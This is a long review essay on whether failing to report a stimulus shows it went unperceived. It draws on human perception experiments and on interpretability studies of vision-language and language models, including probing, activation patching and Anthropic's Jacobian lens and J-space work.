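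| 5 | Orange or green shape moving for 5 seconds | Colour: 0.12; shape: 0.23; side: 0.03 |

The two results for side in the last experiments could be due to chance, but the others are unlikely to be. In three experiments, some people were shown no extra stimulus and still had to say whether they had noticed one, which allowed a criterion to be calculated. The values were 0.31, 0.85 and 0.45, so people did lean towards "no". In the fifth experiment, for example, 71% of those who were shown the shape said yes, as did 7.2% of those who were not.

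The high figure for colour in the fourth experiment probably reflects inference rather than perception of the shape. People were counting the bounces of either black or white squares, and they were much more likely to miss a shape of the other colour. Someone who had followed the white squares and noticed nothing could work out that the shape was probably black, and so answer correctly without having registered it. The researchers spotted this problem and used orange and green in the next experiment, where sensitivity to colour fell to 0.12.

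The results apply only to groups, because one trial per person is too few to measure anyone's sensitivity. If 27% of the 107 people had seen clearly which side the line was on and the rest had guessed, about 63.6% would have been right. So the result might mean that nearly everyone saw the line dimly, or that a minority saw it well and did not report it. The third experiment makes it less likely that this minority were unsure of their "no", since even the highly confident group did better than chance. But it does not show that everyone in that group registered the line.

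Nartker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people had some conscious experience of what they said they hadn't noticed, since they could answer deliberate questions about it. This is plausible for healthy people, though someone who accepts Michel and Lau's perceptual criterion could say the information was unconscious here too. Either way, "I didn't notice anything" is weaker evidence of not perceiving than most researchers had assumed. It is still evidence, because the people who said yes were much better at describing the stimulus, and a sensitivity of 0.12 is very close to none.

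### Reports that need a cue

Forgetting can also keep people from reporting what they perceived. In 1960 George Sperling flashed grids of letters for a twentieth of a second. In a typical grid of three rows of four letters, people could name only three or four letters before they forgot the rest. Sperling then played a high, medium or low tone just after the grid disappeared to indicate which row to name, and people could name about three of its four letters. They didn't know in advance which row it would be, so about nine of the twelve letters must have been available when the tone sounded.

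Ned Block argues that people experience more than they can report. Sperling's participants said they had seen all the letters, and Block sees no reason to doubt them. If he is right, the participants consciously perceived letters they could not have named without the cue, and claim (4) is true of those letters.

However, a person might experience a grid full of letters without experiencing each one as a particular letter. The cue might then have made the person experience the letters in one row as particular letters. In 2009 de Gardelle, Sackur and Kouider included rotated and mirror-reversed letters in such displays, and people often took them for ordinary letters. Phillips argues in *Perception and Iconic Memory* that Sperling's experiment shows at most that *information* about the letters persisted. Either an experience of all the letters or an unconscious trace that the cue brought to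 consciousness would explain why the information was available.

Researchers can test whether a cue can do that. Sergent, Wyart and colleagues (2013), in *Cueing Attention after the Stimulus Is Gone Can Retrospectively Trigger Conscious Perception*, used a single patch of very faint stripes, which anyone could hold in memory. After the patch had gone, a cue drew people's attention to where it had been. The cue made them better at detecting the patch and judging its tilt, and they rated the patch as more visible. The cue still helped when it came 400 milliseconds after the patch.

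Perhaps people had seen the patch all along and the cue only stopped the memory from fading. In *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli*, Thibault, van den Berg and colleagues (2016) tested this by having 17 people rotate a second patch until its tilt matched the first one's. They used a statistical model to divide the answers into guesses, which are spread over all angles, and informed answers, which cluster around the correct angle. The cluster should get narrower if the cue protected a fading memory, whereas there should be fewer guesses if it made an unseen patch visible.

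Without a cue, people guessed on about 45% of trials. A cue on the correct side 100 or 400 milliseconds after the patch led to fewer guesses than a cue on the wrong side, though the later cue had a smaller effect. The answers that weren't guesses did not become more precise. Thibault and colleagues conclude that the cue made people conscious of patches they would otherwise have missed. *New Evidence for Retrospectively Cued Perception* (Szaszkó, Stolte and colleagues, 2024) found that people relied more on cues shown after the target when the target was harder to see.

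This rules out a memory that gradually blurs, but a memory that disappears all at once would also produce guesses. People waited at least half a second before answering, so some may have seen the patch and completely forgotten it. Thibault and colleagues reply that someone who fails to report a single recent stimulus probably did not perceive it consciously. That is reasonable, but it treats a missing report as evidence of not perceiving, which claim (4) denies. The experiment therefore cannot refute someone who accepts (4) and insists that the patch was seen and forgotten.

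An experiment with words is more informative because it tested *what* the late cue brings back. In *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word after its sensory trace is gone*, Rimsky Robert, Lisi and colleagues (2026) flashed words for 12 to 48 milliseconds between strings of symbols that masked them. About a fifth of a second later, people heard a word that was either related, such as "porcupine" after "hedgehog", or unrelated. A related word made them better at naming the hidden word and at telling whether there had been one, but not at saying whether it was in capitals or whether it had been above or below the centre of the screen.

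People who see a word normally know what it looked like. When people named the word correctly, they were also right about its position 98.5% of the time after an unrelated cue, but only 85.7% of the time after a related one. So on some trials the related cue seems to have made people conscious of a word but not of its appearance. If the cue had merely reminded them of something they had already seen, they should have remembered the word's position too.

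Some people did catch a few letters of the hidden word, as Rimsky Robert and colleagues acknowledge, but hearing "porcupine" and working out the rest does not easily explain the whole pattern. If the extra correct answers came from such fragments, a related cue should have changed how closely people's wrong answers resembled the hidden word, and the researchers found no sign that it did. They also ran experiments in which the spoken word was the hidden word itself. People were better at telling capitals from small letters when the spoken word came first, but not when it came afterwards. If they were simply combining a clue with a few letters, it should have helped in either order.

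A late report can therefore depend on a perception completed after the stimulus had gone. This affects (3′), which applies only to features that a system both registers and gives priority. Before the cue, the visual system had registered the word, but perhaps nothing had given it priority. A correct answer after the cue shows that the information was there earlier, but not that the person had already perceived the word, consciously or not.

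### Doing without reports

Since questions and cues can change what people perceive, some researchers avoid asking people what they see. In binocular rivalry, each eye is shown a different picture, and people see first one and then the other. If the pictures contain patterns moving in opposite directions, the eyes tend to follow whichever pattern the person currently sees. Frässle and colleagues used these eye movements in 2014 to track what people saw without button presses. Activity in the frontal lobes, which had seemed to accompany changes in perception, was much weaker when people did not have to report those changes.

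These no-report methods still depend on reports, because researchers first have to check that the eye movements match what people say they see. The methods are useful when someone could report a stimulus but has no reason to. If a person cannot report a stimulus under any conditions, nobody can check whether the eye movements indicate an experience or only processing in the visual system. And as Block has pointed out, people who do not have to report what they see may still think about it, so removing the button press does not remove everything that normally follows perception.

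### Before the learner has a word for it

Some people can't report a feature because they haven't learned to pick it out, or because they can pick it out but haven't learned to name it. In 1955 James and Eleanor Gibson showed people a coiled scribble, then asked them to recognise it among very similar scribbles on a series of cards. People improved without being told whether they were right. The Gibsons concluded that they had begun to respond to differences that had been there from the start, such as the number of coils. Eleanor Gibson established the study of perceptual learning, a lasting change in perception brought about by practice.

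In one kind of perceptual learning, which the psychologist Robert Goldstone calls attention weighting, people come to attend more to features that matter for a task and less to others. In a 1994 study, he had people sort squares by size or by brightness. Afterwards they were better at telling squares apart by the feature they had used. The philosopher Kevin Connolly uses this kind of shift in attention to explain why pine trees look different to someone who has learned to recognise them. Their attention now goes to the shape and arrangement of the needles, though they may not be able to say so.

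Biederman and Shiffrar found in 1987 that sorting newly hatched chicks by sex, the standard example of a skill that is hard to put into words, is easier to explain than its reputation suggests. They told beginners where to look and what shape to look for, and the beginners' accuracy on difficult photographs rose from about 60% to more than 80%. The feature had been visible in the photographs, but most beginners had not known that it mattered.

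A learner who attends to a feature but cannot name it may have no word for it, in which case being less cautious about reporting it would not help. A matching task would let them show whether they can use the feature without naming it. If they can pick out the scribble with the same number of coils but cannot say what the scribbles have in common, they can use the feature and lack only the description. A learner who also fails the matching task may not have registered the feature yet, or not well enough to use it, though they may pass with practice.

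Tests of what learners can report also need enough trials. People find a target faster in a cluttered display that they have seen before, and many researchers concluded from their experiments that this happens without people recognising the display. When Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks combined these experiments in 2016, they found that people recognised the displays slightly more often than chance. The individual tests had been too small to detect this. The learning may still be mostly unconscious, but failing to find awareness in a small test is weak evidence that there was none.

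Michel and Lau argue against Phillips that if blindsight were just unfamiliar vision, patients should learn to use it, as people who receive pictures through touch or sound learn to use those unfamiliar experiences. After many years and experiments, GY was still poor at telling which of his answers about the blind field were right. This counts against the idea that he only needed practice, though some experiences may be too faint for anyone to learn to judge.

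### Caution in a system that only writes

Researchers can't measure a language model's pupils or watch it point, but they can apply signal detection theory to its answers alone. Suppose they give a model many passages, half of which contain a spelling mistake, and ask whether each passage has one. If the model says yes to 30% of the passages with a mistake and 5% of the others, its sensitivity is 1.12 and its criterion is 1.08, as in the example with the light. The researchers can then show it pairs of passages and ask which one has the mistake. If it does much better than its yes-or-no answers suggested, those answers were cautious.

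Researchers can also look at the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers. Imagine that a model gives "yes" a probability of 4% when there is a mistake and 1% when there is none. If the system always picks the most likely token, it will answer "no" every time, and an observer who sees only the text will find no sensitivity to the mistake, although the probabilities show that it makes a difference. The closest equivalent in people is a confidence rating, which is itself a report.

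Caution in a model can mean that it requires strong evidence before it reports a mistake, perhaps because its training penalised false alarms more than misses. It need not involve any fear of being wrong. An instruction such as "mention a mistake only if you are certain" could have the same effect. But a model might also answer "I didn't notice anything unusual" as a stock phrase, because people often answer that way, regardless of what is in the passage. To distinguish caution from a stock phrase, researchers could encourage the model to report mistakes more often. A cautious model's hits should rise faster than its false alarms at first, whereas a model with no usable information about the mistake would report one equally often whether or not it was there.

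A model that mentions no mistake because nobody asked about mistakes is more like the novel reader who does not mention the language. It may have been summarising the passage, and a good summary leaves out most of what its writer noticed.

Delay also works differently in a model. Sperling's letters had disappeared by the time the tone sounded, but a passage normally stays in a model's input while the model answers. The model could therefore answer a late question correctly by examining the words again. However, attention heads in most language models read only from earlier positions, so a question that follows the passage cannot change the activity at the passage's positions. The model has to answer from what its layers have already computed there. Because that activity includes the identity of the words, the model might still first detect the mistake while processing the question.

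Putting the question *before* the passage can change how the model processes every word that follows, much like giving people a cue in advance. If a model finds the mistakes only when the question comes first, then when it read the passage first, it probably did not pick them out in any form it could use later. If it finds them equally well in both orders, researchers still have to examine the model's internals to learn whether it had already registered the mistakes or went back to the words after reading the question.

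## Image-reading models that look at the right place and answer wrongly

When a vision-language model answers a question about a picture wrongly, researchers can check where its attention weights fell. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Seeing but Not Believing*, using pictures in which people had marked the region containing the answer. In one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, the early layers put most of their weight on the question, while deeper layers concentrated on small parts of the picture, usually the marked ones. Across several families of models, the deep layers favoured the marked region even when the answer was wrong. Liu and colleagues conclude that models "often perceive the visual evidence" in such cases.

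Attention weights alone don't establish that conclusion. If the question is about the total on a receipt, high weights on the total show that a layer selected that part of the receipt, but not that it read the digits. A large weight need not mean a large contribution, either. The weights are also averages over many wrong answers, so they could be high even if attention was well placed for only some of those answers.

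To improve the models' answers, Liu and colleagues then used about 100 examples to find the layers whose weights best matched the marked regions. For each new picture, they darkened the parts that those layers gave little weight and asked the question again. The table shows how often the answers exactly matched the correct one, averaged over four sets of questions that mostly involve reading text in pictures.

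| Model | Original picture | Highlighted picture | Source of the highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 73.4% | 78.4% | Its own attention |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 69.3% | 75.8% | Its own attention |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.6% | 61.2% | Its own attention |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.3% | 75.3% | Its own attention |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 38.5% | 49.6% | Qwen2.5-VL's attention |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 49.4% | 54.1% | Qwen2.5-VL's attention |
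| InternVL3.5 8B | 79.3% | 83.2% | Qwen2.5-VL's attention |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 79.3% | 82.9% | Qwen2.5-VL's attention |

The average gain was 5.67 percentage points, whereas telling the models to attend to the evidence changed their scores by less than one point. LLaVA-NeXT gained the most, but it used another model's attention because a technical problem prevented the researchers from extracting its own. The four models that used their own attention still gained about 5.5 points on average, so their attention weights contained useful information about where to look. The gain doesn't show that they had extracted the answer the first time, because they may have located the evidence but still needed help to read it.

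### One study of attention, reported twice

Two papers seem to contradict Liu and colleagues. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) and *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) both report that the structure of a model's attention is almost unrelated to whether its answer is right. Both papers report the same study, so they count as one piece of evidence. They share a code repository, three models, a pooled set of 3,090 examples and their main results, and all seven people who wrote the first are among the nine who wrote the second.

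Mann and colleagues measured how widely attention was spread over the picture and how many separate clusters it formed. Both measures were almost uncorrelated with whether the model answered correctly (−0.012 and 0.001). The models still depended on what they attended to, since hiding the most attended 30% of the picture lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 points in PaliGemma.

The disagreement with Liu and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because they measured where attention fell, while these two measures capture how concentrated it was, and a model can concentrate on the wrong object. When Mann and colleagues trained a network on full attention maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5, it did predict correctness to some extent, scoring 0.725, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe of the residual stream at a single layer scored 0.956.

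They also examined 100 wrong answers that LLaVA-1.5 gave to questions about whether an object was present. In about 15% of them, the model's attention was concentrated on the right object. In one case it attended only to a chair and answered "No" to "Is there a chair?" Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 23%. Even so, attention seems to have been well placed in only a minority of these errors.

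About 22% of *correct* answers came with scattered attention, mostly on questions about the whole scene, such as "Is this a rainy day?", which may have no single right place to look. A correct answer may not depend on visual detail. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, blurred pictures in stages until the outlines of objects were indistinguishable. On one test of whether objects were present, about half of the answers never changed, and more than 90% of those were correct.

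### Extra legs and extra rectangles

The altered animals provide evidence from probes as well as from attention. Vo and colleagues first tested five then-leading models, which counted correctly in every unaltered picture. When an animal had an extra leg, the models were right 2.12% of the time and gave the usual number 94% of the time. People who saw the altered animals for two seconds were right 93.75% of the time, so the extra legs were not hard to see.

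The probes were for a much smaller model, LLaVA-OneVision-S. Vo and colleagues trained them on 5,598 pictures of mammals and tested them on 696 others. They repeated the experiment with drawings of four or five rectangles, for which there is no usual number. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Source of the answer | Four or five legs | Four or five rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the vision encoder | 95.26% | 99.42% |
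| Probe after the projection | 91.24% | 98.41% |
| Probe of the last language layer | 89.08% | 100.00% |
| The model itself | 49.71% | 65.52% |

The rectangles suggest that memorised knowledge is only part of the explanation, because the model got a third of them wrong even though it had no memorised answer to override the right one. When the researchers cropped the animal pictures to show only the lower half, the model said "four" for 78.30% of the five-legged animals, down from 99.43%. But it was no better at counting, and its overall accuracy fell from 49.71% to 41.95%.

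The probes may also have detected traces of editing in the altered animals rather than the extra leg, because an image generator had added the leg to pictures of normal animals. This concern doesn't apply to the rectangles, which needed no such editing.

The attention maps come from a different model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its later layers attended to the relevant parts of the Audi badge, altered flags, patterned grids and three-legged animals, but the model still gave wrong answers. Vo and colleagues show examples of this but do not count how often it happened. They have therefore shown that one model represents the number of legs and that another sometimes attends to the right region, but they have not shown that any single model does both.

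### Four explanations

A model could attend to the right region and answer wrongly for at least four reasons.

| Explanation | Prediction | Did the model perceive the feature? |
|---|---|---|
| It selected the region but did not extract the feature | Nothing inside the model distinguishes pictures that have the feature from pictures that lack it | No, though it may have perceived the object |
| It extracted the feature, but the usual answer overruled it | The feature pushes the output towards the right answer, and errors match what is usual | Probably, if the push is strong enough to count |
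| The encoder extracted the feature in a form the language layers cannot use | A probe can read the feature in the encoder, but no question gets the model to use it | No, only the encoder registered it |
| The model is biased towards "no" | It says "no" too often whatever the picture shows, and does better when it has to choose between pictures | Possibly, since its "no" is weak evidence |

More than one of these can be true of the same error.

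### Whether the feature was extracted

A probe's failure to find a feature suggests, but does not prove, that the model did not extract it. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that probes of 14 vision encoders recovered counts well but rarely recovered the complete answer on two tasks, one of them about how colours are distributed. The paper warns that the information might still have been there, because the probes used an average over all the patches of a picture.

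*Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) gives a good reason to take that warning seriously. It lists five concepts for which a model answered at least 93% of questions correctly but no probe exceeded 67%. Three of the concepts concerned a part of a person, such as the hair. Such a part covers only a few patches, so it has little effect on an average.

For simple features, models usually seem to extract the right information even when they answer wrongly. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked two models about the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 photographs. At each layer, they converted the activity at the object's patches into a ranking of words and checked whether, say, "red" ranked above the other colours. They estimate that the evidence for the right answer was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's.

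A probe can also find evidence that isn't there, so they calculated a lower bound. Let u be the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence, and v the share in which it finds none after the researchers have obscured the object, for example by blurring it. They assume that the probe would come up empty at least as often if the evidence were truly missing as it does when the object is obscured. The share of errors with evidence present is then at least

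1 − u/v.

For LLaVA-1.6, u is 15.6% and the bound is 77.5%, which implies that v is about 69%. The bound for Qwen2.5-VL is 61.0%.

However, these errors may not be cases of well-placed attention. In both models the picture comes before the question, so the activity at the picture's patches is the same whatever the question is. A model can represent a traffic light as red at those patches without having selected the light for its answer. When Veikherman and colleagues increased attention to the object, they corrected errors with detectable evidence at twice the rate of other errors, which suggests that in some of these errors the model had attended to the object too little. Those errors resemble the strong but unattended stimuli that people fail to report, so they are not evidence about what happens when a system does attend.

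### Overruled by what is usual

Zhou and colleagues looked for the point in the model where the usual count overrides the true one. They used the altered pictures from Vo and colleagues and trained probes to read the count at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. They examined errors in which the model gave the usual count. In 49.8% of these errors for a small Qwen2.5-VL model and 62.5% for a larger one, the probe at some middle layer gave the true count a probability above 50%. In later layers, the usual count became more probable than the true one.

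This is roughly what overruling predicts, though it leaves a large share of the errors unexplained. An intervention on the small model complicates the account further. Zhou and colleagues took 197 pairs of pictures that differed in the count, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. While the model processed the normal picture, they replaced its activity at the last position, one layer at a time, with its activity from the altered picture. They measured how far each replacement moved the model's scores towards the true count.

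Replacements in the early and middle layers had almost no effect, even where a probe could read the true count. The effect grew most in layer 27 of 36, where a replacement just before the attention step moved the scores by 0.067 and one just after it moved them by 0.227. Much of the information that affected the answer therefore arrived late, when attention copied it from other positions. The count that was readable earlier seems to have gone largely unused, rather than being used and then outweighed.

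A replacement at the very end of the model moved the scores by 0.301 on average. Nothing comes after that point, so this is the altered picture's whole effect on the output. It multiplies the odds of the true count against the usual one by e^0.301, or about 1.35. If "three" had been 100 times less likely than "two", it would now be 74 times less likely. The extra leg therefore pushed the output slightly in the right direction, although the model answered correctly for only 6 of the altered pictures, compared with 138 of the normal ones.

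Whether that is enough for perceiving depends on how one reads (3′), which requires the feature to have priority in guiding what the system does. Here the usual count had priority. If a defender required only *some* influence, any feature that slightly changed a probability would count as perceived, and the claim would lose most of its interest.

Molmo-72B, which can point to objects before it counts them, provides better evidence than a probe. Vo and colleagues found that it counted the legs of altered animals correctly 48.90% of the time overall and 90.11% of the time when it pointed. The model determined when it pointed, so the pictures in which it did may have been easier. Still, a model that can locate and count each leg can use that feature to guide what it does, which a successful probe cannot show.

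Accompanying text, like memorised knowledge, can outweigh a picture. Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, gave four models a picture together with a document that made a false claim about it. The models changed between 34.8% and 71.4% of the answers they had got right when the document was accurate. Some of those right answers may have come from the accurate document rather than the picture.

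Their analysis is useful because it separates weak evidence from evidence that a model underweights. They measured how strongly the picture alone (x_I) and the document alone (x_T) moved a model between the two answers. They then fitted the effect of both together as

w_I x_I + w_T x_T.

An ideal observer would set both weights to 1. A small x_I means that the model extracted little information from the picture, whereas a small w_I means that it extracted some but underused it. All four models had a w_I below 1. LLaVA-1.6 gave the document 1.23 times the weight of the picture, but InternVL3 gave it 0.68 times the weight, so this type of model does not inherently weight text more heavily than pictures.

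### A form the language layers cannot use

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes three models that made mistakes when listing the coordinates of points in a chart. Probes recovered the points' positions from the vision encoders with 100% accuracy but were less accurate on the language layers. These charts have no usual answer that a model might give instead of the right one, so the errors more likely come from how the language layers take in the information from the vision encoders.

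*Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) also found that information that simple probes could hardly read at the end of one vision encoder became much easier to read in the component that connects the encoder to the language model. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) found that models recalled facts about a pictured thing more successfully when their late internal states resembled those produced when the text also named it. Perhaps a picture has to put the language layers into much the same state as a word would before they can retrieve stored facts. But this finding is a correlation, and a blurred or unfamiliar picture could cause both a different state and a wrong answer.

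The rectangles may be another example. A probe could recover the number of rectangles perfectly from an average over positions in the last language layer, so the number may have been present at the image patches without reaching the position that produces the answer.

If the form is the problem, retraining the language layers should help. Zhou and colleagues trained their small Qwen model on altered pictures, which raised its accuracy on the examples they analysed from 11.6% to 65.2%. Transferring only retrained language layers into the original model produced the same improvement, so the original encoder must have supplied enough information for most of the right answers. This result also fits overruling, since training could have taught the language layers to rely less on the usual count. Under either explanation, success after training doesn't show that the original model perceived the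 legs.

### A bias towards "no"

The model that attended to a chair and denied that there was one might say "no" too readily. Mann and colleagues describe a similar error by PaliGemma. Shown a picture of a dog on a surfboard and asked whether the dog was wearing a collar, the model attended closely to the dog and answered "No", although the red collar was clearly visible. Support for "Yes" rose over the first ten layers and fell back by the fourteenth. The final probability of "No" was only 54.6%, so a model slightly less inclined to say "No" would have answered correctly.

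Two errors cannot establish a bias. That takes hit rates and false alarm rates, which accuracy alone does not reveal.

The results from Vo and colleagues count against a general bias towards "no". They asked five leading models questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" about altered pictures, to which the right answer was always "no". The models answered only 25.11% correctly. When shown the normal and altered animals side by side and asked whether the number of legs was the same, they answered "no" just 11.76% of the time. These models erred towards "yes", or towards whatever is usual. A bias towards "no" could still explain some errors in two other models, LLaVA-1.5 and PaliGemma, but it cannot explain why a model answers "four" when asked for a number.

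### Sex from a photograph of the retina

In all these cases the model is asked about the feature itself, but a system can also use a feature to reach a correct conclusion without being asked about it. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It learned to tell men's eyes from women's. Given one photograph of each, it would rate the man's as more likely to be male about 97% of the time. Eye doctors had not known this was possible and could not say what the network was using.

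In 2023, Delavari and colleagues looked for the cues by training their own network and studying maps of the areas that influenced its answers. They listed 14 ways in which male and female retinas might differ, and five of these held up in two further sets of photographs. For example, men's retinas had longer, more branched blood vessels and a darker area around the optic nerve. A group of eye doctors who had been guessing at chance did clearly better after learning the differences.

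Claim (4) holds here simply because the network can only output answers about sex, so the lack of a report about the blood vessels is no evidence that it failed to perceive them. Claims (1) and (2) are harder to establish because they need a particular feature F. The five differences are real, and people can learn to use them, but the network may have relied on others that nobody has thought to look for. Its accuracy shows that it registered *something* about the retina that differs between the sexes. To say that it perceived the branching of the vessels, researchers would have to change only the branching in the photograph and see whether the answer changed.

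## Language models that use a feature they name only when asked

Unlike the retina network, language models can answer questions about almost any feature of their input, so researchers can compare a model's internal activity when it only uses a feature with its activity when it has to name that feature. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran several such comparisons, mostly on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found features that guided the model's writing but were missing from the small part of its activity that its answers to questions depend on. When a question called for one of these features, the feature appeared in that part.

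### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens lists the words a model's activity disposes it to say, including words it might say later as well as the next one. An older method, the logit lens, takes the activity at a middle layer and applies the matrix that normally turns the last layer's vector into scores for tokens. This method assumes that every layer represents things the same way, and in the earlier layers it mostly produces word fragments. The Jacobian lens first translates the activity into the form the last layer uses.

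A small change to the residual-stream vector h at layer l and position t passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vectors at position t and at later positions. The Jacobian is a table of these effects. If raising one number in h by 0.01 raises a number in a final vector by 0.02, the entry for that pair is 2.

The effects depend on the text. In a prompt about capitals, a representation of France may push the model towards "Paris", which says little about what that representation does elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged the Jacobians over 1,000 prompts, over positions t, and over every position t′ from t onwards:

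Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t).

To read the activity at layer l, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps:

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗhₗ)).

Here norm rescales the vector, and W turns it into a score for each token. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activity would, on average, make the model more likely to say. Each row of the matrix WJₗ corresponds to one token, and Gurnee and colleagues call that row the token's J-lens vector.

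The J-space consists of all the activity that a few J-lens vectors can produce when added together with positive weights. The number of vectors has to be limited because there are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so enough J-lens vectors could produce almost any activity. Gurnee and colleagues usually allow at most 25, because about that many are active at once. The J-space component of some activity is the point in the J-space nearest to it, and this component never accounts for more than about 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

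A word might appear in the lens even if the model doesn't use it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. To rule it out, the researchers swap two words inside the model. If the activity contains 3 units of the J-lens vector for "soccer" and 0.5 of the one for "rugby", the swap changes these amounts to 0.5 and 3 and leaves the rest of the activity unchanged. When the model had silently picked soccer as a sport, this swap made it answer "Rugby".

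The lens can only find concepts that have a one-token name. It shows "photosynthesis" as "phot", for example, and may miss other concepts altogether.

### A count that guides the line breaks

Gurnee and colleagues used eleven short passages with lines of a fixed width to study how a model keeps track of line length. They gave the model three tasks: continue the passage, say how many characters a line has, or give only the first letter of that number. They also swapped every count in the forties for the corresponding count in the sixties. The table shows the results for one passage.

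| Task | Numbers in the lens | Output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Line breaks in about the right place | Line breaks in the same place |
| Give the count | At 20 positions | "46" | "65" |
| Give its first letter | At more than 20 positions | "F" | "S" |

The answer clearly followed the swap, although an exact swap would have given 66. The other passages showed the same pattern, and the model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial.

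The unchanged line breaks are weaker evidence than they seem. If no number is active in the J-space, a swap has almost nothing to exchange, so it would probably leave the output unchanged whatever the model relied on. Stronger evidence is that the model broke its lines in about the right place while the lens detected no numbers. The lens can detect counts, since it did so when the task called for one, but it may detect numbers less well than other things. In a separate test, swapping one country for another redirected the model's answers to questions about the country in 42 of 48 cases, but swapping number words never redirected its answers at normal strength.

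Gurnee and colleagues found similar results for grammar and style. Before each passage, they asked the model either to predict the next word or to name a property of the text. When the model had to predict a word where the grammar required an adjective, it chose "unacceptable", and "adjective" appeared nowhere in the lens. When they asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared in the lens at three positions in the same passage. The model also continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", but the lens showed the dialect's name at few or no positions unless the question asked for it.

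### Spanish that matters only for some tasks

The name of a passage's language behaves differently from the count, because it appears in the lens whether or not the task requires it. Gurnee and colleagues used eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated. In one example they swapped "Spanish" for "French":

| Task | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | "Spanish" | "French" |
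| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | "Hola" | "Bonjour" |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it has one French sentence) | "Yes" | "Yes" |

Across the eight passages, the swap changed the answer on nearly every trial in which the model had to name the language or reason from it. It hardly affected continuing the text or noticing the foreign sentence. Anthropic compares continuing the text to how people speak grammatically without thinking about grammar.

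Here the lack of an effect is informative because "Spanish" was active, so there was something to swap. But the researchers made the swap only at the tokens of the question. The passage's tokens kept their normal activity, and the model could still have read the language from them. So the experiment shows that writing Spanish did not depend on "Spanish" in the J-space *at the question*, but it may have depended on the J-space elsewhere.

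In a cruder experiment, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. The strongest version of this cut accuracy to nearly zero on questions with a hidden intermediate step. The model still wrote fluently, classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage about as well as before. But its translations, summaries and sonnets became much worse, falling well below those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Fluent writing therefore seems to need little from the J-space, but it is not obvious in advance which tasks will need more.

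Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define automatic processing in a model as processing that does not need the J-space. It would then be true by definition that automatic processing bypasses the J-space. The experiments are more interesting if "automatic" keeps its ordinary meaning, because then translating a sentence might or might not have turned out to need the J-space.

### The part of a concept that drives the answer

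To compare the J-space with the rest of the model's activity, Gurnee and colleagues needed representations found without the lens. They recorded the activity just before the model responded to "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the resulting vector into a J-space component, made from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component typically accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

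The model next had to think of an item from a category and name it. The researchers swapped its choice for another item, using only one of the concept vector's two parts at a time and scaling both to the same size. Swapping the J-space component put the new item among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so on 5%, and that effect disappeared when the researchers stopped the new item from entering the J-space at later layers.

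This result is less surprising than the percentages suggest, because the lens selects directions by their effect on what the model says. Reasoning is a better test, since the model can use a word there without saying it. When asked how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has, the model answers "8" without mentioning a spider. Swapping the hidden "spider" for "ant" changes the answer to "6". On 90 questions of this type, swapping the J-space component of the hidden step changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases. Swapping the rest of the step's representation did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers kept the swapped concept out of the J-space.

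However, the contents of the J-space need not come from the input. When the researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python, "python" rose sharply in the lens. The output of a probe trained to tell from activity outside the J-space whether code was Python barely changed. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense strongly activated a probe for tense while "past" stayed far down the lens's list. So the presence or absence of a word in the J-space is not enough to show whether the model registered the corresponding feature.

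Bogdan and Lindsey found a related difference between two formats in which a model stores the names and traits of people and things. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the model uses one format for whatever the text is currently discussing and another for what it discussed earlier. When asked directly, the model can access only information in the "current entity" format. If a story has moved on from Anna to Ben, the model may still hold information about Anna in a form it cannot use in its answers. This is closer to a real inability to report than the line count is, because asking about the information in the older format does not make it accessible.

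### In use before it is reportable

The model can report the line count in the ordinary sense, because it answers "46" when asked. But while it is only continuing the passage, the count that guides its line breaks is not in a form that its answers draw on. Claim (4) holds in this case, and for more than spoken reports. A researcher who searched the J-space for everything the model was ready to report would have found no number, and might have wrongly concluded that the model had not registered the line's length.

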